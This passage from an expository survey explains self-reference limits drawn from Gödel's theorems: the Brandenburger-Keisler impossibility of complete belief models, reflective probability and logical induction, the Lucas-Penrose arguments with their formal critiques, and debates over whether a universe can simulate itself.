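In many games, what Ann should do depends on what she believes about Bob, including what he believes about her. Some of her beliefs are therefore about what Bob thinks she believes. For example, suppose both are unsure whether a coin has landed heads. Ann has a probability for heads, and she also has beliefs about Bob's probability, about his beliefs about hers, and so on without end.

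John Harsanyi found a compact way to describe such a hierarchy. Siniscalchi (2007) explains in *Epistemic Game Theory* that it uses "types", each of which comes with a probability distribution over the basic facts and the other player's types. In the simplest case, each player has only one type. Suppose Ann's type gives heads a probability of 1/2 and Bob's gives it 3/4. These two numbers completely determine both players' hierarchies. Ann, for example, is certain that Bob's probability is 3/4, certain that Bob is certain that hers is 1/2, and so on.

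Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that, under mild mathematical conditions, one space of types contains every possible hierarchy of this kind, provided that each player's beliefs at different levels are consistent and that the players take this for granted about each other. In this universal type space, Ann's types correspond one-to-one with the probability distributions over the basic facts and Bob's types. Cantor's theorem does not rule this out. There are more sets of types than types, but the distributions assign probabilities only to well-behaved sets, and there are no more such distributions than types.

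Brandenburger and Keisler proved in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006) that no such space exists for another kind of belief. In their models, Ann in each of her states considers certain states of Bob possible, and Bob in each of his considers certain states of Ann possible. Ann believes a set of Bob's states if it contains every state she considers possible. She assumes the set if it contains exactly those states and no others. Her assumption is therefore her strongest belief about Bob and implies all her other beliefs about him.

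A model is complete for a language if, for every non-empty set of one player's states that the language can define, some state of the other player assumes that set. No finite model is complete, because the number of states needed keeps growing. If Bob has two states, they form three non-empty sets, so Ann needs three states, one to assume each set. Her three states form seven non-empty sets, so Bob needs seven states, and so on.

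For infinite models counting does not settle the question, because an ordinary language has infinitely many formulas but no more of them than there are whole numbers. Brandenburger and Keisler therefore use a diagonal argument. Its informal version is a belief that Ann cannot have:

"Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

Formally, let D be the set of Ann's states x such that, in every state of Bob's that Ann considers possible in x, Bob considers x impossible. Suppose that in some state x, Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then in every state of Bob's that Ann considers possible in x, Bob considers exactly the states in D possible. There are two cases.

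- **x is in D.** Ann's state x considers at least one state y of Bob possible, since the models require this of every state. Since y assumes D, y considers x possible. But x is in D, so y does not consider x possible.
- **x is not in D.** Then x considers possible some state y that considers x possible. Since y assumes D, x must be in D.

Both cases are impossible, so no state of Ann believes that Bob assumes D. The models' own first-order language can define D, since it can refer to each player's states and to what those states consider possible. Brandenburger and Keisler show that in a complete model D would have at least one member. Some state of Bob would then assume D, so the set of Bob's states that assume D would not be empty, and some state of Ann would assume that set. That state of Ann would believe that Bob assumes D, which is impossible. So no model is complete for its own first-order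 language.

| | Mertens and Zamir | Brandenburger and Keisler |
|---|---|---|
| A belief consists of | probabilities | a set of states considered possible |
| The model must contain | every coherent hierarchy of probabilities | an assumption for every non-empty set definable in its first-order language |
| Result | such a model exists | no such model exists |

The two theorems do not conflict, because they require different things of the model. The impossibility depends on allowing each player to assume every set the language can define, including sets defined by what the other player does not consider possible. Brandenburger and Keisler found complete models for a language with belief and assumption but no negation. Complete models also exist for some languages that cannot mention what players consider possible. If players need only be able to believe each set, not assume it, there is a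 model for every language. A model can also be complete for one player alone, for example if each set of Bob's states is assumed by some state of Ann's but not the other way round.

*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) restates the argument as a fixed-point lemma, which connects it with the general diagonal argument that Yanofsky took from Lawvere. The result still allows Ann and Bob to know each other perfectly. In a model with two states for each player, Ann in her first state may consider only Bob's first state possible, and Bob in his first state may consider only Ann's first state possible. Each player then knows the other's state exactly. The theorem implies only that some other belief is missing from the model.

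### Self-knowledge with a margin of error

An agent that can refer to its own beliefs may still know them approximately. Some of this work began with the question of how a program could trust a successor whose reasoning is as powerful as its own. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced "true" and "false" with probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the work, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language cannot contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function.

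Let P assign a probability to every sentence of a language that itself has a symbol for P. These probabilities must fit logic, so that every theorem has probability 1, for example. The reflection principle requires that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

An agent that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.699 and 0.701, and within every other such interval around 0.7.

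The diagonal lemma still provides a sentence G, similar to the liar, that is equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2", but G no longer leads to contradiction.

- If P(G) were less than 1/2, the agent would be certain of this by the reflection principle, and so certain of G. Then P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were more than 1/2, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain that G is false. Then P(G) would be 0.
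- So P(G) = 1/2.

The agent therefore gives probability 1/2 to the statement that P(G) is less than 1/2. For any margin above zero, such as a millionth, it is certain that P(G) is within that margin of 1/2, but it is not certain that P(G) is exactly 1/2. If it were certain of the exact value, it would be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0. The principle avoids this because its inequalities are strict, so the interval always has some width.

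Christiano and his co-authors proved that a function P with these properties exists, but not that any program can compute it. The agent gives probability 1/2 to there being some whole number n such that P(G) is below 1/2 by at least 1/n, yet it gives probability 0 to this for each particular n. PA would be in a similar position if it were omega-inconsistent.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves a related limit for probability functions that settle every sentence of arithmetic by whether it is true of the ordinary whole numbers. No formula of arithmetic can define such a function, because the formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

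The reflection principle describes the agent from outside, and the agent need not believe a similar principle about itself. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* shows that such an agent can be certain that its probabilities fit logic, but cannot assign positive probability to that claim and a reflection principle stated in its own language both being true.

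### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs a program that approximates this kind of self-knowledge. The program assigns a probability to every sentence of a language such as PA's, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises these probabilities every day as it computes and receives new theorems.

The construction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.5 on day n means traders can buy or sell shares for 50 cents that day. The program is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

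A logical inductor learns to estimate its own current probabilities almost exactly. If its probability for a sentence lies between a and b, at least a small margin from either end, then on the same day it gives a probability close to 1 to the statement that this probability lies between a and b. If the probability lies outside that range by at least a small margin, it gives the statement a probability close to 0. Both the margins and the errors shrink towards zero over time.

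For each day n, let Gₙ be a sentence equivalent to the statement that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If these prices kept falling well short of 50 cents, the sentences would be true, and traders could profit without limit by buying shares. If they kept rising well above 50 cents, the sentences would be false, and traders could profit by selling. So the price of Gₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows.

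*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that logical inductors also trust their future probabilities, again allowing for limited precision. If a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 0.9, then on that supposition it already gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.9 or more. This does not commit the inductor to the claim that if it comes to believe the sentence, the sentence is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

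Gödel's second theorem still has a counterpart for logical inductors. The probability that a logical inductor for PA assigns to a sentence approaches 1 only if PA proves the sentence, and 0 only if PA refutes it. So if PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), the probability of Con(PA) approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and his co-authors call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

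*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests another way for an agent to trust its own reasoning, using a program that estimates how likely a claim is to be true based on informal arguments. The program treats the existence of a good argument as evidence for the claim, but not as a guarantee, so Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to it. For example, standard set theory, like PA, can prove each finite set of its axioms consistent, but not all of them together. The program could still conclude that all the axioms together are almost certainly consistent, and revise this estimate if it later found an argument against their consistency.

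## The human mind and the argument that it is not a machine

Gödel's theorems limit what a machine can prove about itself. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds do not share this limit and so are not machines. If they are right, the popular claim about self-description may be true of computers but not of people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that the computational theory of mind, which holds that the human mind is a computer, would also be false.

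### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues as follows:

1. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, and the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. A consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
3. We can see that this sentence is true.
4. Therefore no machine is a complete or adequate model of the mind.

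Lucas compares the dispute to a game. A mechanist, who holds that the mind is a machine, specifies a machine, and Lucas names a truth that it cannot produce. The mechanist may add this truth as an axiom, but the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. Even a rule that adds Gödel sentences without end does not help the mechanist, because the rule has a finite description and so the result is still a formal system with its own Gödel sentence.

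Alan Turing pointed out that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines. Lucas replies that he does not need to outdo them all, because the mechanist claims that Lucas is one particular machine.

### The assumption of consistency

Most logicians think the argument fails at step 3. Gödel's proof shows only that the Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove this too. To assert the sentence outright, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent. He can reasonably claim to know this about Peano arithmetic (PA). But a system that proved everything a human mind can prove would be far stronger than PA, and he might have no way to tell whether it was consistent.

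Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, illustrates the problem with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when he wrote. If the hypothesis is false, a finite calculation can show this, so PA refutes it. PA with the hypothesis as an added axiom is therefore consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Anyone who claimed in 2018 to see that this system was consistent was claiming to know the answer to an open problem.

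The same reasoning applies to any statement that a certain program runs forever. Someone who could tell whether any given formal system is consistent could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops, which no machine can do. Anyone who argues from the premise that the mind has this ability has already assumed that the mind is not a machine.

Lucas knew that his argument required the human mind to be consistent, and he defended that assumption. He wrote that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy, and withdraw a claim when they notice the contradiction, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He added that the second incompleteness theorem excludes only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, so a mind may still argue informally that it is consistent. He also argued that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all.

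These are reasons to trust human reasoning in general, but they do not establish whether a particular set of axioms is consistent. People who are willing to correct contradictions may still have some they haven't found. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was part of common-sense thinking and turned out to be inconsistent.

In *Satan stultified* (Lucas, 2003), first published in 1968, Lucas argues that his opponent must grant the missing premise. A mechanist who claims that Lucas is equivalent to a system T has to accept that T is consistent, because an inconsistent system would not be equivalent to him. Lucas can then produce T's Gödel sentence as true, which T cannot do.

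The philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected to a step of this kind. I can see that if my lottery ticket has the winning number, I have won, but it does not follow that if it has the winning number, I can see that I have won. Lucas answers that once he is granted that T is consistent, he can follow Gödel's proof to its conclusion. But he is then using a premise that T lacks. If we added that premise to T as an axiom, the extended system would prove the sentence too. Lucas would call this a different machine, but he has also gained a new premise.

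### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). His version can be set out like this:

1. Suppose that mathematicians follow an algorithm when they judge what is true.
2. If they could know that the algorithm is sound, meaning that it yields only truths, they could see that its Gödel sentence is true, although the algorithm cannot establish it.
3. If they could not know this, they would be obeying obscure rules that they could never understand. But each step of a mathematical proof can be reduced to something simple and obvious.
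4. Therefore mathematicians do not follow an algorithm.

Penrose later stated his conclusion more cautiously: human mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm". In a reply to nine commentaries, Penrose (1996) remarks that none of them disputes this. The conclusion still allows that mathematicians use a sound algorithm they cannot know to be sound. Step 3 is meant to exclude this possibility, but it concerns only the steps of finished proofs. Each of those steps may be simple even if the program that finds and accepts them is too complicated for anyone to check.

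In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose gave a new argument that does not require anyone to examine the algorithm. In this argument, "I am F" is short for "the system F contains all the methods of mathematical proof that humans can in principle use", and F′ is F with "I am F" added.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Then F is sound, and so is F′.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
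4. I have just perceived that if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F′ is supposed to capture exactly this kind of insight.
5. So I can perceive something beyond the powers of F′, and therefore I am not F.

Step 2 depends on the general principle that whatever I can prove is true. The philosopher David Chalmers objected in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) that one cannot consistently know this about oneself. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner that can form self-referential sentences and believes that all its beliefs are true ends up believing everything.

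Penrose replies that the contradiction disappears if the argument covers only statements of the form "this computation never stops". He imagines a being that judges all such statements correctly and may assert nothing else. The being can privately reflect that its judgements are always true without creating a paradox.

However, this restriction seems to leave a gap at step 4. The statement "If I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true" is partly about me, not just about a computation, so a system that contains only what I can prove about computations need not contain it.

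Penrose accepts that it is logically possible for mathematicians to follow a sound algorithm without being able to perceive that it is sound. He finds this far-fetched, because the algorithm would have to answer subtle questions correctly that played no part in our remote ancestors' survival. He thinks it more likely that natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. But evolution could also have produced a general capacity that is computational, so his argument does not settle whether human understanding is computational.

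The computer-checked proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are evidence that machines can discover new mathematics. They do not settle whether Lucas and Penrose are right, because both arguments are compatible with a machine proving any particular theorem, and a proof that a computer can check is a proof in a formal system.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a lecture at Brown University in 1951. Either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that no human proof could ever solve. He added that both might be true. Koellner sets out the reasoning, in which "humanly provable" means provable by an idealised human mind without limits of time or memory:

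1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the humanly provable sentences.
2. Everything humanly provable is true, so F proves only truths.
3. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is an arithmetical truth that F does not prove.
4. This truth is therefore not humanly provable. Its negation is not humanly provable either, because it is false.

This argument, unlike Lucas's, does not require anyone to know what F is or that F is consistent. Gödel said that if such a system existed, we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it proves is correct.

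Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that human reason can settle every mathematical question, but he did not claim to have proved either. He expected a proof that the mind is not a machine once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts such as truth.

He also thought that both possibilities count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every finite machine, it surpasses the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If there are mathematical problems that humans can never solve, mathematics is not our own creation, because a creator necessarily knows all the properties of what he creates. This last claim is doubtful, since a programmer can write a short program without being able to find out whether it ever stops.

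### A machine that does not know which machine it is

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf examined Lucas's argument in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf, 2003), which first appeared in 1967. He argues that Gödel's theorems refute a philosophical view only in combination with further assumptions. In this case, as Lucas reports, three claims about a machine W cannot all be true:

- W can do arithmetic, and I can prove that it can.
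- I can prove everything that W proves, and I can prove that this is so.
- W proves everything that I can prove.

If all three were true, I could prove that W is consistent, because I could prove that it never goes beyond what I can prove. W would then prove its own consistency, which no consistent machine of this kind can do. Lucas rejects the third claim. Benacerraf points out that one could instead keep it and deny that I can prove the necessary facts about W, in which case I might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

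Lucas replied that this makes mechanism empty and also omega-inconsistent. The mechanist holds that some program represents Lucas, although for each particular program there is an argument that it does not. But without independent knowledge that the program is consistent, the argument shows only that Lucas cannot know that the program represents him, and it may still do so.

The logician William Reinhardt made this precise in the 1980s with a theory that combines arithmetic with an operator K for what an idealised mind can know. The mind knows the axioms of arithmetic and all logical truths, and it draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows. Everything it knows is true, and when it knows something, it knows that it does. It also knows that these principles hold. Unlike the logic S5, the theory can express statements about particular machines, and it does not assume that when the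 mind doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't.

Koellner uses EAT, a version with a truth predicate. In the table, M(e) means that machine e produces exactly the arithmetical sentences that the mind can know, and ∃e means "there is an e such that".

| Claim | In symbols | Is it consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|---|
| The mind matches some machine | ∃e M(e) | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that it matches some machine | K ∃e M(e) | Yes (Carlson) |
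| There is a particular machine that the mind knows it matches | ∃e K M(e) | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims differ only in the order of two symbols. Suppose Ann has a ring of keys. She can know that one of them opens the door without knowing which one.

The third claim leads to a contradiction. If the mind knew that it matched machine e, it would also know that e produces only truths, since it knows that everything it knows is true. It would therefore know that e is consistent. Since e matches the mind, e would prove its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem it would then be inconsistent. A mind that knows only that it matches some machine cannot reason this way, because it does not know which machine's consistency to assert.

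Reinhardt conjectured that the second claim is consistent with these principles. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000, using results about infinite ordinals. An idealised mind can therefore know that it is a machine and that everything it knows is true, provided it does not know which machine it is.

Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, proves that a machine can know its own code if it gives up knowing that whatever it knows is true. For any number n, he starts with the axioms of arithmetic and the principles about knowledge, leaving out the principle that whatever the machine knows is true. He adds the statement "I know exactly what program n lists" and the statement that the machine knows each of these axioms. A program can list everything that follows from these axioms, and one can calculate that program's number from n.

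By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n lists everything that follows, so the statement "I know exactly what program n lists" is true. The resulting machine knows its own code, and everything it knows is true, but it does not know that everything it knows is true. According to Horsten's *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability* (2005), Gödel asked in 1972 whether there is anything paradoxical about a machine that completely knows its own program. As this example shows, there isn't, unless the machine also knows that everything it knows is true.

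A machine can know things about another machine that it cannot know about itself. Alexander describes a series of ranked machines, each of which knows the exact code of every machine in the series, including its own, and knows that every lower-ranked machine knows only truths.

### Can either half of the disjunction be settled?

Gödel called his disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner agrees in the sense that EAT proves it. But EAT is consistent with the mind being a machine, so it cannot prove that the mind is not one. Its axioms seem to include everything Lucas and the early Penrose assumed.

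Penrose's new argument needs more than EAT, because it applies truth and provability to sentences that are themselves about truth and provability. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner therefore studies it in DTK, a system that distinguishes sentences that are definitely true or false from paradoxical ones such as the liar. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is not valid in it. DTK can neither prove nor refute that the mind surpasses every machine, and the same holds for the claim that some problems are humanly unsolvable. Stronger principles about human provability do not change this, and Koellner sees reasons to think that a different theory of truth would not help either.

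*Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* similarly concludes that no consistent theory can express Penrose's argument in a straightforward way, and that a working, repaired version depends on a pathological feature of its underlying theory.

Corradini and Galvan (2024) argue in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* that if a formal system matches the mind on arithmetic, the mind can know some statement outside pure arithmetic that the system does not prove. Their claim is consistent with Koellner's result, which concerns only arithmetical sentences, and they accept that a machine might surpass the mind in arithmetic.

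They add that nobody could know that such a superior machine is consistent, but their proof assumes that a consistent system proves only truths. PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent is a counterexample. If we know that PA is consistent, we also know that this system is consistent, even though it proves a false statement, which nobody can know.

Koellner is also sceptical of the terms of the debate. The idealised mind knows every logical truth, including ones with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. No human being comes close to this, and there is little agreement about what such a mind could prove. Benacerraf notes that real people prove only finitely many theorems. A machine could store a list of them, so no argument from Gödel can show that no machine could produce a person's actual mathematical output.

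### Can a brain understand itself?

A looser claim is that, by Gödel's theorem, a brain cannot understand itself. Gödel did say in the 1951 lecture that a finite machine equivalent to the mind could not completely understand its own functioning, but he meant that the mind could not know with mathematical certainty that all the propositions it produces are correct. He was not denying that people could find out how their brains work.

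Torkel Franzén objected that the incompleteness theorem is about formal systems and offers at most an analogy when applied to anything else. A brain has no official list of axioms, and nobody has said what would count as a theorem of a brain. Franzén also stressed that the theorem does not enable people, in general, to see that Gödel sentences are true.

Even if a brain corresponds to a formal system, the conclusion does not follow. The system cannot prove a particular sentence of arithmetic that expresses its own consistency. A neuroscientist could know how every neuron in a brain is connected and how signals pass between them without being able to prove that sentence. A proof of it would also explain nothing about memory or vision.

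The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the theorem also allows people to prove a system consistent by methods from outside it, as Gentzen did for PA.

The counting argument about finite agents and the problem of self-defeating predictions may limit what a brain can know about itself. Neither depends on Gödel's theorem, and neither stops people from learning the general principles of how brains work.

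## The universe treated as a formal system

Some writers apply Gödel's theorems to the universe. They reason that if the universe is a formal system, then no calculation can capture all of it, or something outside it must explain it. One group of physicists concludes that no computer could simulate the universe. But David Wolpert has proved that, under certain assumptions, a computer inside a universe could simulate all of it, including the computer itself.

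### An argument that the universe cannot be a simulation

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, start from quantum gravity, the theory that physicists hope will unite quantum mechanics with general relativity. Many expect it to explain how space and time arise from something more basic. The argument has seven steps:

1. A complete theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system F, with a language for quantum states and fields, axioms that a program can list, and rules that a machine can follow.
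2. F is consistent and can express arithmetic, which physicists need for their calculations.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, F does not prove every truth it can express.
4. The unprovable truths include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a particular black hole.
5. A full account of nature therefore needs more than F. It needs a truth predicate T from outside F, which certifies the truths that F misses and whose axioms no program can list.
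6. A simulation follows an algorithm, so it can reproduce at most what F captures.
7. Therefore the universe is not a simulation.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. The unprovable truths that Gödel's theorem supplies are sentences of arithmetic, and Faizal and colleagues themselves count a sentence of F as true if it holds of the natural numbers. F may well fail to determine the state of a particular black hole, but that would be because physical laws do not determine a system's present state without information about an earlier one. The laws of motion, for example, do not determine where the Moon is today unless one adds where it was at some earlier time.

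The paper also relies on a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. The theorem is about proving that something is complex. As Wolpert explains, above a fairly low level nobody can prove that a particular sequence has the complexity it has. Faizal and colleagues take the theorem to imply that F cannot decide any sentence above a certain complexity. But a sentence stating that a particular number with a million random digits equals itself can be proved in one line, even though no short program prints it.

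The truth predicate has a technical problem too. One condition on T is that it certifies only sentences that hold in every structure satisfying F's axioms. But F's language is first-order, and Gödel showed in 1929 that a first-order system already proves every such sentence. F's Gödel sentence is false in some non-standard structures, so T cannot certify it. Requiring only truth in the intended structure would fix this. T then picks out the set of all truths about F's subject matter, which no program can list, just as no program can list all the truths of arithmetic. The existence of such a set does not show that the universe's evolution from one moment to the next depends on it.

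### Running a process without proving every truth about it

Redden replied in *Provability vs. Execution* (December 2025) that step 6 confuses what a theory can prove with what an algorithm can carry out. His example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at the same time. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

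These rules can imitate any computer program, so no general method can tell whether a given pattern will ever settle down. Yet anyone can work out the next step by counting neighbours. Likewise, any laptop can run the program described earlier, which searches Peano arithmetic (PA) for a proof that the program itself never stops, even though no such proof exists if PA is consistent.

Redden concludes that undecidable questions about a universe do not prevent a computer from simulating it. To rule out a simulation, one would have to show that some natural process gets from one state to the next by solving a problem that no computer program can solve. Nobody has found such a process. Redden's reply rebuts the argument that incompleteness makes the universe uncomputable, but it does not prove that the universe is computable.

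In a sympathetic commentary, *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, Khan (2026) asked for a different clarification, suggesting that the understanding represented by T should belong to nature and not only to human minds. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) agreed in a letter replying to Khan. They hold that nature contains non-algorithmic truths just as it contains solutions to Einstein's equations. They add that critics of Lucas and Penrose could suggest that human reasoning is inconsistent, but nobody can seriously suggest this of reality.

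The letter does not mention Redden's objection, which in any case does not require reality to be inconsistent. A universe that worked like the Game of Life would follow an algorithm and contain no contradictions, yet every formal theory about it would leave some questions open.

### The spectral gap and other undecidable questions

Faizal and colleagues also claim empirical support from undecidable problems in physics. The best-known problem concerns the spectral gap of a material, which is the difference between its lowest energy and the next lowest. A material is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed positive amount however large the sample is, and gapless if other energies come arbitrarily close to the lowest as the sample grows.

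In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can always determine a material's kind from the rules by which its neighbouring particles interact. They did this by translating Turing's halting problem into interactions between particles. According to *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026), the result holds even for particles that sit on a flat square grid and each have a fixed number of basic states. An algorithm does exist for some simpler materials, including certain one-dimensional chains.

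Shiraishi connects a similar property directly with Gödel's second theorem. A material is frustration-free if a single state of the whole gives every pair of neighbouring particles its lowest energy. Three magnets in a triangle are frustrated if each pair has its lowest energy when the two point in opposite directions, because at least two of the three must point the same way. Shiraishi constructs a material whose freedom from frustration is equivalent to the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory:

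1. Write a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops only if it finds one.
2. Design a finite set of square tiles, with rules about which may lie next to each other, that can cover an infinite plane if and only if the program never stops.
3. Give each particle one basic state for each type of tile, and add energy wherever two neighbours break the rules.
4. Grids of every size are then frustration-free if and only if the tiles can cover the plane, and so if and only if ZFC is consistent.

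If ZFC is consistent, this material is frustration-free at every size, but ZFC cannot prove this. For any one size, ZFC can prove it by a finite calculation. Similarly, PA can prove of each number that it does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA, but cannot prove this for all numbers at once. A stronger theory, such as ZFC with the added axiom that ZFC is consistent, can prove that the material is frustration-free at every size.

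Shiraishi also proves that, for any fixed number of basic states per particle, there is a grid size such that any material frustration-free at that size is frustration-free at every size. This seems to conflict with the result above, since one finite check would be enough. But no program can calculate the required size from the number of basic states. For the material built from ZFC, ZFC proves that a sufficient size exists but cannot prove that any particular size is sufficient.

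Some theories in physics therefore do contain undecidable questions. But these questions concern either an infinite family of materials or samples of unlimited size, while every actual sample is one material of one size. The results don't require any actual sample to behave in a way that a computer could not simulate.

### A computer that simulates its own universe

Wolpert assumes what Faizal and colleagues deny, that a program can calculate how the universe changes. His model divides a universe into a computer and its environment, which is everything else. Time passes in steps, the environment has finitely many possible states, and the computer can always add more memory. If w is the starting state of the environment and n is the starting state of the computer, then w and n determine the state of the whole universe after any number of steps. Wolpert makes two main assumptions:

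- Some program can calculate the state of the universe at any step from w and n.
- The computer can run any program. One loads the program as n, and the computer reads its data from the environment.

From these he proves the self-simulation lemma. For every number of steps t, there is a program n such that, whatever state w the environment starts in, the computer eventually stops and its memory contains a complete description of the universe at step t. The description includes the computer's own state at that step.

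Wolpert considers several reasons why this might seem impossible. The computer would have to simulate both itself and everything else, so it would apparently have to be more powerful than itself. The right program would also have to account for its own presence in the computer, and perhaps no program does. Finally, the simulated universe would contain a simulated computer, which would simulate another universe with another computer, and so on, so the calculation might never end.

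Let P be a program that calculates the state of the universe at step t from any w and any program n that the universe's computer starts with. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program n that behaves on input w exactly as P does on inputs w and n. A computer that starts with this n therefore calculates the state of its own universe at step t. It already has enough power for the calculation but needs more time.

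Wolpert proves that the computer can never finish by step t. If it did, its memory at step t would contain a description of the environment and of the computer, including that same memory. The description would have to be longer than itself, which is impossible. For the same reason, no part of a finite agent can always give a complete account of the agent's present state. Wolpert's computer avoids this problem by describing a past state.

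One of his examples shows how the endless nesting disappears. The computer starts by copying the state of its environment, w₀, into its memory. It then repeatedly adds the state of its own working parts at the last stage and the state it calculates for the environment at that stage. These are r₁ and w₁ for stage 1, and so on.

| Stage | Contents of memory | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₀ | the environment at the start |
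| 2 | w₀, r₁, w₁ | the whole universe at stage 1 |
| 3 | w₀, r₁, w₁, r₂, w₂ | the whole universe at stage 2 |

At stage 2 the universe consists of the memory (w₀, r₁, w₁), the working parts (r₂) and the environment (w₂). The memory at stage 3 lists exactly these. Each description contains the one before it, as each of Royce's maps contains a smaller map, but the series goes back only to the start. There are therefore only finitely many layers at any stage, though their number grows without limit, whereas Wolpert writes of an infinite regress of copies of the people running such a computer.

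The lemma also allows solutions that Wolpert regards as cheating. A computer could stay blank until step t and then copy the state of its environment. To exclude this, he suggests cutting the computer off from its environment after an early step. Even then, it could count up to t and then calculate what the environment was like at step t. It could easily include its own state at that step, since it had only been counting.

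The description of step t is finished only after step t, so it records the step rather than predicting it. The lemma is therefore compatible with Wolpert's theorem that no inference device can infer its own answer. Such a computer could not use its simulation to tell the box with two lights in advance which light the box will flash.

The lemma gives another reason to reject step 6 of the argument by Faizal and colleagues. A universe that meets Wolpert's assumptions contains a computer that can run any program, so some questions about the universe's future are undecidable and every consistent formal theory of it is incomplete. Yet a computer can simulate that universe, even from inside it, so incompleteness does not rule out simulation.

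### What the lemma leaves open

Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets his assumptions. Cosmology may not allow a computer to keep adding memory indefinitely. His model is not quantum-mechanical, and he leaves open whether the quantum no-cloning theorem, which forbids exact copying of unknown quantum states, would rule out self-simulation. He also has not worked out how much longer than t the computer would need. Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* notes that the work offers no experimental test.

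A lack of physical resources may be a more practical obstacle. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* reports that the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that a universe like ours lacks the resources to simulate a similar one. Simulism objects that this argument doesn't address the usual simulation hypothesis, and beings in a very different universe might have more resources. But that objection doesn't apply to self-simulation, in which our own universe runs the simulation.

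Some critics of the simulation hypothesis had argued that each simulated universe must be computationally weaker than the one that simulates it, so any chain of simulations must end. The lemma shows that this is not true in general, because a universe that simulates itself has the same computational power as its simulation, although the simulation runs more slowly.

Allowing the environment infinitely many states, Wolpert uses Rice's theorem to show that no general method can answer many questions about simulation. No program can decide, for every universe, whether that universe can simulate itself, whether its computer can run every program, or whether it can simulate some other given universe. Nor can any program always decide whether a self-simulation that is accurate up to a certain step will remain accurate.

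A strange consequence of the last result, according to Wolpert, is that we might live in a universe whose simulation of itself will one day become inaccurate. The simulated people and the people running the simulation would then share a past but have different futures, and he holds that we can never rule this out. That claim goes further than Rice's theorem, which only excludes a method that works for all universes. Someone might still settle the question for one universe, just as one can often see that a particular program stops.

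### Arguments for a ground outside the universe

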